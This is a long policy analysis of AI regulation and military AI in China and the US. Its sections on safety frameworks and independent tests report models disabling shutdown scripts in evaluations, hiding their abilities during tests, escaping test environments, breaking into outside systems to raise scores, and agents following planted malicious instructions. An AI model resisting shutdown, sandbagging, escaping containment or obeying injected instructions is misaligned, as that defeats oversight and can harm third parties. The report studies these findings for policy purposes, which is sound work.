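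An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added its first clause on AI, which supports both development and regulation. The amendment also lets officials fine a company for a first offense instead of only warning it. Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million* puts the maximum fines for the worst network security failures at 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for companies and 1 million yuan for the people responsible. An order to suspend a service would hurt ByteDance far more than such a fine, which it could easily pay.

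The rules on human-like services are closer to consumer protection. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) describes a December 2025 draft that required companies to watch for signs of addiction or extreme distress, remind users to take a break after two hours, and get a guardian's consent before offering a child emotional companionship. New services and those that reached a million registered users needed a security assessment. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the final rules approached. American companies that sell AI companions would consider that a serious restriction.

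Enforcement has focused on failures to control content and to file required paperwork, which account for most local penalties. The CAC ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI in 2025, and by June platforms in Shanghai had removed more than 820,000 items and over 2,700 AI agents. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC also sanctioned Jianying and Jimeng AI over labels in 2026. Both apps belong to ByteDance, so the regulator does act against the largest companies.

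China still has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the plan for 2025. The CAC and other ministries have continued to issue narrower measures, which they can write and change faster than a law.

### Forbidden speech and severe risks

The 31 risks in the security assessment show what Chinese regulators worry about most. Eight concern content that violates core socialist values, such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism and damage to the country's image. Nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list does not include the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or hack a company, or that it could resist being switched off.

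TC260 told companies in its 2024 document to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The document's tests did not cover these dangers, so a company could pass every test without checking for any of them. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* found that the document gave no further details about the dangers and that the draft national standard left the passage out.

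The safety frameworks treat severe risks much more seriously. The first version, in September 2024, already warned that future AI might seize resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 covered catastrophic risks in more detail, as well as open-source models, which Chinese developers were releasing in large numbers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities during tests or broke into outside systems to improve a test score. It attributes these cases to industry reports without naming the companies, but the last one closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

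Version 3.0 reflects the broad meaning of *anquan* by listing threats to official ideology alongside loss of control. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, points out that it also counts foreign export controls among the risks built into AI itself. The framework can shape later standards, but it is not binding, so the CAC cannot punish a company merely for ignoring it.

That may be changing for AI agents. The policy of May 2026 calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behavior by agents, and says users should keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters it would be the world's first. If the standard requires tests for loss of control, Chinese law will cover a severe risk that the current assessment leaves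 out.

### What companies promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.ai), signed safety commitments organized by an industry alliance close to the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for severe risks and be open about their safety work. They face no penalty for breaking these promises. American companies made similar voluntary promises to the Biden White House in 2023.

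Several American companies have published safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published China's best-known framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion and loss of control. The Chinese companies with the most widely used models have been slower to publish their own.

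Chinese AI companies have also published few safety test results. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and AI, looked for safety results for 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found results for 31, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of those appeared by the day of release. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because SemiAnalysis counted different sizes of the same model separately and did not apply one size's results to the others. It also warns that companies may have run tests without publishing the results. Even so, outsiders cannot check whether the vast majority of these models meet their makers' promises.

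DeepSeek has published more than most. In a September 2025 Nature paper, it rated its R1 model's safety as moderate and roughly level with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that adding its own filters made the service considerably safer. People who download the model's parameters do not get those filters with them.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades companies on what they publish and how they manage risk. For its AI Safety Index of December 2025, eight outside experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators:

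| Company | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US (based in the UK) | C |
| xAI | US | D |
| Z.ai | China | D |
| Meta | US | D− |
| DeepSeek | China | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− |

The three leading American companies did clearly better than the Chinese ones, but xAI and Meta did not. The institute campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, so it grades every company strictly. Its method also favors companies that follow American habits of disclosure. In an earlier edition, it acknowledged that Chinese companies rely less on their own rules because the state already regulates them.

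### What independent tests found

The most detailed comparison comes from CAISI, the US government's testing center. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with nearly all malicious requests when testers used a common trick. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in material they encountered. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

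DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate or misleading Party narratives four times as often as the American models. A model trained on Chinese text might do that anyway, but the combination fits the rules well, because Chinese regulators test what a model says about politics but not whether a stranger can take over an agent.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip export controls. Trump's AI plan ordered the tests, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results, claiming that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to check which tests CAISI chose, but it hardly accounts for differences this large. The models tested are also more than a year old.

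More recent tests also found weak protection against cyber misuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking a simulated network. The American models ran without their safeguards, so the test did not compare the two countries' protections. The Standard reports that Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment at the British institute in August. American models have also escaped test environments, with worse consequences.

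Chinese groups have also started to test Chinese models publicly. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on a DeepSeek model released in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model behaved more safely than earlier versions in several of them. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of runs. The figure fell to 2 percent when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek and used the same public access as any customer. The group cautioned that the model often seemed to recognize the tests and so might behave differently in ordinary use.

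In November 2025, Concordia AI launched a platform that tests about 50 models from 15 developers in several countries for risks in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It compares the harm a model could do with how reliably the model refuses to do it. Concordia depends on good relations with the Chinese companies and officials it works with, which could make it more lenient than CAISI. But it uses the same tests for every country's models, and a company cannot easily dismiss its findings as American propaganda.

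### What happens after a company publishes its model

Chinese regulators can order a chatbot off the market, but they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users may remove or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders can hardly inspect their safety rules.

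In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party estimate that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model takes a few thousand dollars of computing. They say an American developer found that model about as good at building complete exploits as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. If that finding is right, the precaution had lost much of its value by September. The committees also cite press reports that an attacker who broke into South Korean banks that autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

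Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents because the more restricted American models were less useful. But the CAC cannot recall open-weight models, which leaves a large gap in China's rules because so many of the best Chinese models are open-weight.

China may be about to narrow that gap for reasons of its own. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed requiring an export license for the core technology of the largest models, including their parameters. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the proposal covers a model that meets any one of these conditions:

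- Training it took at least 10²⁶ computing operations. No released Chinese model had reached this level by October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a major public list, which could be for overall performance, efficiency or even how much people use it.

Companies already have to register such exports beforehand, though it is unclear whether posting a model online counts as an export. ChinaTalk sees the proposal for frontier models mainly as a way to protect valuable know-how, but it would also give officials a chance to stop companies from releasing a dangerous model abroad. In the meantime, the proposal gives companies a reason to release their largest models quickly, because it would exempt technology that is already public.

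### Whether Chinese companies copied American models

The House committees say that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. According to their report, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used networks of proxies and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. The committees also say that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. They want Congress to support American open-weight models and punish illicit copying, so they have an interest in making the threat look large. Some of their evidence is classified.

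In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By its count, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, or less than 1 percent of the total. Anthropic can see its own traffic, but it competes with these companies, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked its count.

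DeepSeek denied a similar accusation involving OpenAI. It told the reviewers of its Nature paper that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it used contained many texts written by OpenAI's models. Even if that is true, DeepSeek could still have gained some of the benefit of training on OpenAI's answers. There is fairly good evidence that some companies collected other models' answers on a large scale, but there are only estimates of how much this improved their own models.

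Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, affects safety because it can copy the model's skills without the filters and monitoring around it. It also undermines the argument that China moves faster because it does without oversight. To the extent that Chinese companies catch up through distillation, their speed comes from American research, and cutting American safety rules would do nothing to stop them.

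### Whether competition loosened China's rules

China had a chance to regulate generative AI strictly in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CAC's first draft would have imposed duties that no company could fully meet. The final measures, three months later, were much milder:

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Models that a company does not offer to the public | No exemption stated | Exempt |
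| Training data | The company guarantees that it is true and accurate | The company takes effective steps to improve it |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | The company takes effective steps to make them more accurate |
| After a forbidden answer | Retrain the model within three months | Retrain or otherwise correct it, with no deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of their own; other laws apply |

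Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and government research institutes had objected to the draft, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The law firm Slaughter and May titled its summary of the final text *Full steam ahead* (2023). The CAC did not say it had eased the rules to catch up with the US, but Chinese companies were far behind at the time, and the changes removed the duties that would have slowed them most. The CAC kept the security assessment and filing requirements and the ban on content that threatens the Party's rule.

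Singer and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describe a longer pattern in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). Beijing tightened control of technology companies when it felt confident about the economy and its technology, and relaxed it after growth slowed and ChatGPT showed how far behind China was. On their account, a slow economy weakens Chinese rules, and so does competition, much as it weakens American ones. Dropping the AI law from the 2025 plan and severe risks from the draft national standard fits this pattern, although neither change has a published explanation.

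In 2026 the rules became stricter, even though Chinese models still trailed American ones and a rival's success can weaken safeguards. Higher fines took effect in January, the agent policy followed in May and the rules on human-like services in July. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also reports tougher enforcement of the labelling rules. Incidents at American companies seem to have contributed to the tightening. On September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems.

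Beijing still wants AI to develop quickly. Framework 3.0 calls innovation the "first priority" and promises to tolerate errors in supervised trials. On November 26 the National Data Administration published draft rules to make more data available for AI, according to the law firm Kangxin. The government is making models easier to build while tightening control over some of their public uses. It has kept control of political speech throughout, even when this delayed Chinese chatbots by months.

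### Evidence that would settle the question

Chinese officials have shown that they will hold up an AI service over speech, but there is no public case of them doing so over the risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Such a case would do the most to change the evidence about severe risks. If the CAC delayed a profitable model because it failed a test for dangerous abilities, that would count for more than another framework. The new standard for agents is a good test. It would restrain companies if it set pass marks and kept failing products off the market, but would change little if it only required them to manage risks.

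The delay is easier to measure. If the CAC published when each developer filed a model and when the agency cleared it, researchers could compare the wait with the time American companies spend on testing. Companies could also publish safety results on the day they release a model, which would let SemiAnalysis repeat its count and see whether disclosure had improved.

Evaluators need to compare companies' safeguards more fairly than they have so far. They would have to send the same requests, in Chinese and English, to each company's own service with all its protections on, and then to the downloadable version if there is one. Ideally, American and Chinese testers would do this together, since neither government is likely to trust results that the other produced alone.

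## What restrains the Chinese military's use of AI

China's rules on chatbots cover services for the public, so they do not apply to software the PLA buys for its own use. Only the Party can restrain the PLA. Party leaders can halt any program and imprison the people who run it. Chinese military engineers have also published frank doubts about whether AI is ready for battle. But nobody outside the Party can check whether the PLA tests its AI properly before using it.

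### Commanders, commissars and inspectors

The Party puts two officers in charge of every large unit. The commander plans and leads operations, while a political commissar of equal rank oversees loyalty, promotions and discipline. Both sit on the unit's Party committee, which makes the most important decisions collectively, although the commander can act alone in an emergency. Inspectors from the Central Military Commission investigate officers of any rank. Xi, as the commission's chairman, has the final say on every major military question.

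The state's Central Military Commission has almost the same members as the Party's, as Fakti.bg's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals* explains. China's legislature formally removes members of the state commission. It dismissed two generals in August 2026, seven months after the Defense Ministry announced investigations into them, so it was confirming a decision the Party had already made.

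A commissar can keep an officer he distrusts away from a targeting program. But checking an officer's loyalty doesn't show whether the software works, and no independent legislator, judge or reporter can investigate that either. Outsiders struggle even to learn who commands the PLA's forces. In November 2026 the PLA had not announced the new chiefs of its regional commands, and reporters worked out who they likely were from insignia and seating at a Party meeting, according to The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026).

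### The purges up to 2026

The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022. By October 2026 only two were left, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who had led the PLA's anti-corruption investigations. The purge went through these main steps:

- In 2023 the Party began removing commanders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles, and officials who bought equipment. Li Shangfu lost his post as defense minister that October. He had earlier run the commission's department for developing and buying weapons.
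- In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission, and Miao Hua, who ran its political work, according to The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026).
- In May 2026 Li and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe, received suspended death sentences, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.
- In September 2026 the Party expelled Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking officer after Xi, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff.
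- In October 2026 the Party's Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions of officers and civilian officials. It also promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. Attendance at the meeting was 74 percent, the lowest since Mao's time, by a calculation in NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026).

The purges show that the leadership can punish anyone in the PLA, but not that it punishes people for unsafe weapons. *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Party accused Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli of disloyalty, corruption and dereliction of duty. The official English notice, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (Xinhua, 2026), mentions only "serious discipline and law violations". Nobody outside the Party has been able to examine the evidence.

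Corruption can ruin a weapon. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported a US intelligence finding that some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel. People who would fake a missile's fuel could also fake an AI system's test results, so removing them might make the results more reliable. But an officer who has seen his superiors disappear has good reason not to report that a system his leaders want has failed its trials. He might also refuse to approve anything new, in case someone blames him later. Zhang Shengmin is the commission's only general, so its members know more about investigating officers than about judging weapons.

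### Whether leaders who distrust officers will trust machines

PLA publications have for years used the phrase "five incapables" to criticize commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Leaders with such a low opinion of their officers may prefer machines, which also do not pose the same risk of corruption or coups.

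The opposite prediction is that leaders who insist on deciding everything themselves will not delegate to machines either. *China Bets Big on Military AI*, by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that the PLA's centralized decision-making may prevent it from making good use of AI that advises commanders.

Both predictions could be right, but for different kinds of AI. Software that gathers reports from every unit at headquarters gives leaders more control over their subordinates, while a drone that chooses its own targets after losing its radio link gives them less. Leaders who want control should therefore welcome the software but fear the drone. However, in a war over Taiwan both sides would jam each other's radios, and a drone that had to wait for orders might be useless. Military need could push the PLA toward autonomous weapons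 even if its leaders disliked them.

### Coups and flattering software

*The Dictator's Army* (2015), by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, examines why some authoritarian armies fight well and others badly. She found that rulers who fear a coup organize their armies to prevent one. They promote loyal officers over able ones, limit realistic training, make officers wait for orders from the top, and discourage units from sharing information. These practices make it harder to plot against the ruler but also harder to win a war. Rulers who worry more about foreign enemies have less reason to adopt them, and North Vietnam's army fought well under an authoritarian government.

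Targeting software would work less well under these measures, though Talmadge was not writing about AI. Such software works best when ships, aircraft and satellites pool their data, and developers need realistic exercises to train it. Whether the PLA follows such measures is debatable. The Party accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of forming cliques, which suggests that Xi feared a rival center of power. Yet since 2015 the PLA has reorganized itself so that its services can fight together, as a ruler worried about foreign enemies would want.

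AI could also mislead a dictator. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that it can reinforce an autocratic government's ideology and fantasies. Machine learning finds patterns in data, and where people are afraid to speak openly, much of the data repeats the official view. If leaders act on the software's answers and officials report success, those reports can become training data for the next version. Elections and a free press give democratic leaders some information that neither their officials nor their software has filtered.

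The historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted that AI could turn dictators' desire to concentrate all information from a handicap into an advantage. Farrell rejects this in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023). They disagree about whether a ruler's main problem is too little data or data that nobody dares to correct.

Purges could make that problem worse. In the mathematical model of *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a University of Chicago working paper, repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but means he would suffer more if he lost power. He then cares more about loyalty and less about competence, so he makes more mistakes.

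The theories lead to different expectations for the PLA:

| Theory | AI in command | AI in targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders prefer machines that obey | Software replaces officers' judgment | Weapons attack without waiting for officers |
| Leaders refuse to delegate | Software informs headquarters, but people decide | Software finds targets, but people order attacks |
| Talmadge's theory of coup prevention | Headquarters sees a lot, but units share little | Each service relies on its own data, so software makes more mistakes |
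| Farrell and colleagues' theory of delusion | Forecasts confirm what leaders believe | Software overstates how well attacks have worked |

### What Chinese military writers expect from AI

The PLA describes its modernization in three overlapping stages: "mechanization" (modern machinery), "informatization" (computer networks) and "intelligentization" (AI). Stokes (2024) explains in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* that Beijing considers these stages necessary to keep up with changes in warfare.

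Some PLA writers expect that combat will one day move too fast for human minds to follow, an idea that gave Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) its title. Researchers have also written about a "battle brain", an AI system for command, though NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes it as a distant prospect.

A more recent study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), found more caution. It reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with statements by senior officers. It found that the PLA wants AI to speed up its "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, but that many decision-makers were beginning to see that AI could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

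The best evidence of such doubts comes from Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. He read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote 16. Most of the experts he cites thought the US was ahead. They described problems such as these:

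- China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI. Its exercises are smaller and less intense than real battles.
- Some units record data on paper and seldom digitize it. The services also have trouble sharing data with each other.
- AI systems often cannot explain their recommendations, and people may be unable to control them fully. The authors feared that this could lead to attacks on civilians or friendly troops, or to a war that nobody intended.
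- The PLA lacks good standards for testing AI weapons, and testing them in every possible situation is impossible.

These complaints contradict the idea that Chinese officers will accept any machine that offers speed. Leaders who want obedience have reason to distrust a machine whose behavior nobody can predict. Talmadge's theory would also predict the trouble with data sharing and exercises. But that trouble is weak evidence that fear of coups is the cause, because Bresnick points out that the US military also has trouble with data and with building AI it can trust.

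The articles have limits as evidence. Authors with access to secret programs could not write about them, and censors may have removed stronger criticism. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counted some recommendations as signs of weakness. Most important, the authors can warn the PLA but cannot stop it from using a system they consider unsafe.

### What the PLA is trying to buy

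Contracts show what the PLA spends money on, which is often more revealing than what its officers write. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used software to find and translate the requests, then read many of them. CSET's earlier *Harnessed Lightning* examined 343 AI contracts from 2020. The two figures do not show how fast demand has grown, because the studies counted different things.

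Many requests were for software to advise commanders. The PLA wanted it to predict unrest and political tensions from news, social media and business data, and to suggest responses. Probasco and colleagues connect this interest with the PLA's lack of trust in its officers' decisions. This supports the prediction that leaders will turn to machines, though so far only for advice.

Most targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking ships, submarines, vehicles and satellites. A few were for assessing damage after a strike, and one was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. These requests are consistent with leaders wanting machines to find targets and people to order attacks. However, the researchers found no requests for major weapons and saw no classified documents, so the PLA could be developing autonomous weapons that its public requests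 do not mention. Some of the Chinese authors Bresnick cites wanted more autonomy because enemies can jam a drone's communications.

The delusion that Farrell and his co-authors fear seems most likely to arise in the political forecasting software that the PLA has requested. Suppose Chinese analysts predict that Taiwan would surrender quickly because they believe Xi expects it. Software trained on their reports would probably make the same prediction, and its forecast would look more objective than the reports. But the PLA also asked for software to analyze foreign news and think tank reports, which could contradict the analysts. No public evidence shows how well these systems forecast, or whether Chinese leaders use them.

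The PLA also wants to monitor people's phones. One request was for software to score "personnel" for risk based on the websites they used, though the researchers could not tell whether these people worked for the PLA. Any such system needs a threshold for raising an alarm, as *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) points out in discussing how dictators control the public. Lowering the threshold to miss fewer real threats means accusing more innocent people.

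Suppose an army of two million contains 2,000 disloyal people. Software that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 1,800 disloyal people and almost 20,000 loyal ones. Leaders who trusted it would ruin the careers of about 11 loyal people for every disloyal one they caught, which would spread fear without making it much clearer whom to trust.

### Whether a Chinese company can refuse the PLA

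Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he took charge of a new commission to run it. Under this policy, the PLA invites civilian companies to bid for military work, and officials encourage universities, laboratories and defense firms to share technology.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 organizations. It looked more closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these reported no state ownership, and those firms won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defense sector. CSET says it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused private firms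 to win so many contracts.

A Chinese company can usually refuse military work by not bidding for it. The small contracts and public invitations to bid suggest that the PLA often looks for willing suppliers rather than forcing unwilling ones. The law does give the government stronger powers. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 requires organizations to accept lawful requisition of their property, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires them to assist state intelligence work. Neither law plainly requires a company to design a targeting tool in peacetime, but a company that objected could not take the question to an independent court.

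A company's refusal to supply the military may also achieve little. In October 2022 the Chinese robot maker Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in promising not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers training with a rifle-carrying robot dog that closely resembled a Unitree model. The company said it did not sell to the military, but anyone can buy such a robot from a dealer and arm it.

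Open-weight models are even easier to obtain, because the PLA can download them without asking their developers. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests to install DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek could not have withheld models it had already released, even if it had wanted to refuse the PLA as openly as Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's demands.

### What China has published about limits

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN conference on conventional weapons. In it, China called on countries, especially the major powers, to develop military AI cautiously and not to seek absolute military superiority through it. It said people should keep control of weapons, be able to suspend them at any time, and bear final responsibility for their use. It also asked governments to train operators and make AI more reliable.

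These principles would rule out some dangerous uses of AI if the PLA followed them. But the paper is a diplomatic statement and does not specify which officer must approve a weapon, what tests it must pass or who would investigate a failure. It also leaves "human control" open to interpretation, as does China's position in later UN talks on autonomous weapons.

Outside researchers know of no public Chinese rule comparable to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Bresnick found in 2024 that the PLA had not published official guidance on its concepts for fighting intelligentized wars. The PLA may have secret rules. Its regulations on testing military equipment, which took effect in February 2022, require performance trials, trials under combat conditions and checks after equipment enters service. The public summary of the regulations gives no methods or pass marks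 for AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether they solved the problems that Chinese experts had described.

A secret rule can still prevent an accident if officers obey it. But only the PLA can see whether they do, and foreign governments have little reason to trust a rule they cannot read.

### Whether competition has led the PLA to cut testing

Chinese military experts who believe the US is ahead feel pressure to keep up, while many American officials fear that China is ahead, so both sides have a reason to hurry. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* quotes an analyst who believes China sees a need to be "a first mover (or close follower)" in generative AI on the battlefield.

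Many of the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues studied gave suppliers only three to six months, but the small budgets suggest that these were mostly experiments. The short deadlines don't necessarily mean that the PLA sends untested systems to troops, and trying many cheap prototypes may even help an army find faults earlier. The researchers had no information about how the systems performed or whether the PLA adopted them.

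The short deadlines have already become an argument for speed in the US. Probasco and colleagues say China's fast purchasing should encourage the Pentagon to reform its own, though they also want it to adopt AI responsibly. A Chinese officer could make the same argument after reading Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand for faster work. Each military could then treat the other's experiments as a reason to shorten its own tests.

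Researchers could check how many of the contracts they already have require testing by someone other than the supplier, how much time they allow for it, and what happens to a product that fails. They could then compare contracts from before and after August 2023, when the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years. If the PLA cut testing time for similar drones soon afterward, but not for unrelated equipment, American competition would be a likely cause. A cut across all equipment would suggest another cause, such as Xi's goal of modernizing the PLA by its centenary in 2027.

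Contracts can show only what the PLA demanded. To find out whether it cut testing, outsiders would need test records, accident reports or testimony from people who worked on the programs. Foreign intelligence agencies may have some of this. The PLA's inspectors could have more, since they have spent three years investigating the people who bought its weapons. But the inspectors report to the same commission that sets the deadlines.

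## What restrains the US military's use of AI

Unlike the PLA, the Pentagon publishes its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can compare it with what US forces do. But the directive restricts less than many people believe, and the officials who apply it all answer to the defense secretary. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has also cut several offices that test weapons, review their legality or investigate mistakes.

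### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once activated, while semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a person has selected.

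The difference between the two can be small. An operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, but one who sends a drone to attack any tank of a certain model has not, because the directive treats a model of tank as a class of targets. The drone is therefore an autonomous weapon.

Most autonomous weapons need a "senior review" at two stages:

1. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. They check that its design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and takes account of risks to anyone who is not a target. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review.
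2. Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research, and the three officials decide again. By then, tests must have assessed how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Lawyers must have finished a full review.

A weapon that changes substantially, for example by getting new algorithms or a new kind of target, has to go through both stages again. Other weapons never need the senior review:

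| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a ship an operator chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Gun that shoots down missiles fired at a base, with an operator who can stop it | No | It defends people against objects, under supervision |
| Jammer that picks out drones and disables them by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against objects |
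| Drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them | Yes | It selects its own targets |
| Robot that guards a base and decides which people to shoot | Yes | The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only objects |
| Software that breaks into enemy networks by itself | No | The directive does not apply to cyber weapons |

The exclusion of cyber weapons has become more important since 2023, as frontier models have become better at hacking.

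### What the directive does not require

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each strike, though many people believe it does one or the other. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The directive allows a commander to release a drone that will choose its own targets, provided the weapon has passed the review and the commander understands how it is likely to behave.

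How much human judgment is "appropriate" depends on who decides. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* argues that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the policy makes this clear. The vagueness has a practical reason, since a sailor facing a salvo of missiles has seconds to respond, while a planner choosing a building to bomb may have days. But it also lets officials approve very different degrees of control without breaking the rule.

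The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the officials responsible for the review asks. The directive's separate testing requirements and its instruction to follow the law of war still apply. The Harvard clinic criticizes the lack of transparency about waivers. A war with China would probably create urgent needs for many weapons at once.

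It is hard to tell how much the senior review has restrained the Pentagon. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that in 2019, seven years after the policy was first issued, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or officials had granted waivers. The prospect of two rounds of senior approval may also have led designers to keep a person in control. A Department of Defense official described the 2023 revision as "a clarification, not a major change".

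### The revision that Trump ordered

On June 5, 2026, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The memorandum also replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes the framework that barred agencies from taking humans out of the president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

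Trump's memorandum keeps some safeguards. AI systems must be reliable and controllable, agencies must test them, and commanders remain responsible for respecting Americans' civil liberties. The memorandum also tells agencies to make sure that no company can switch off an AI system that troops depend on, an issue at the center of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

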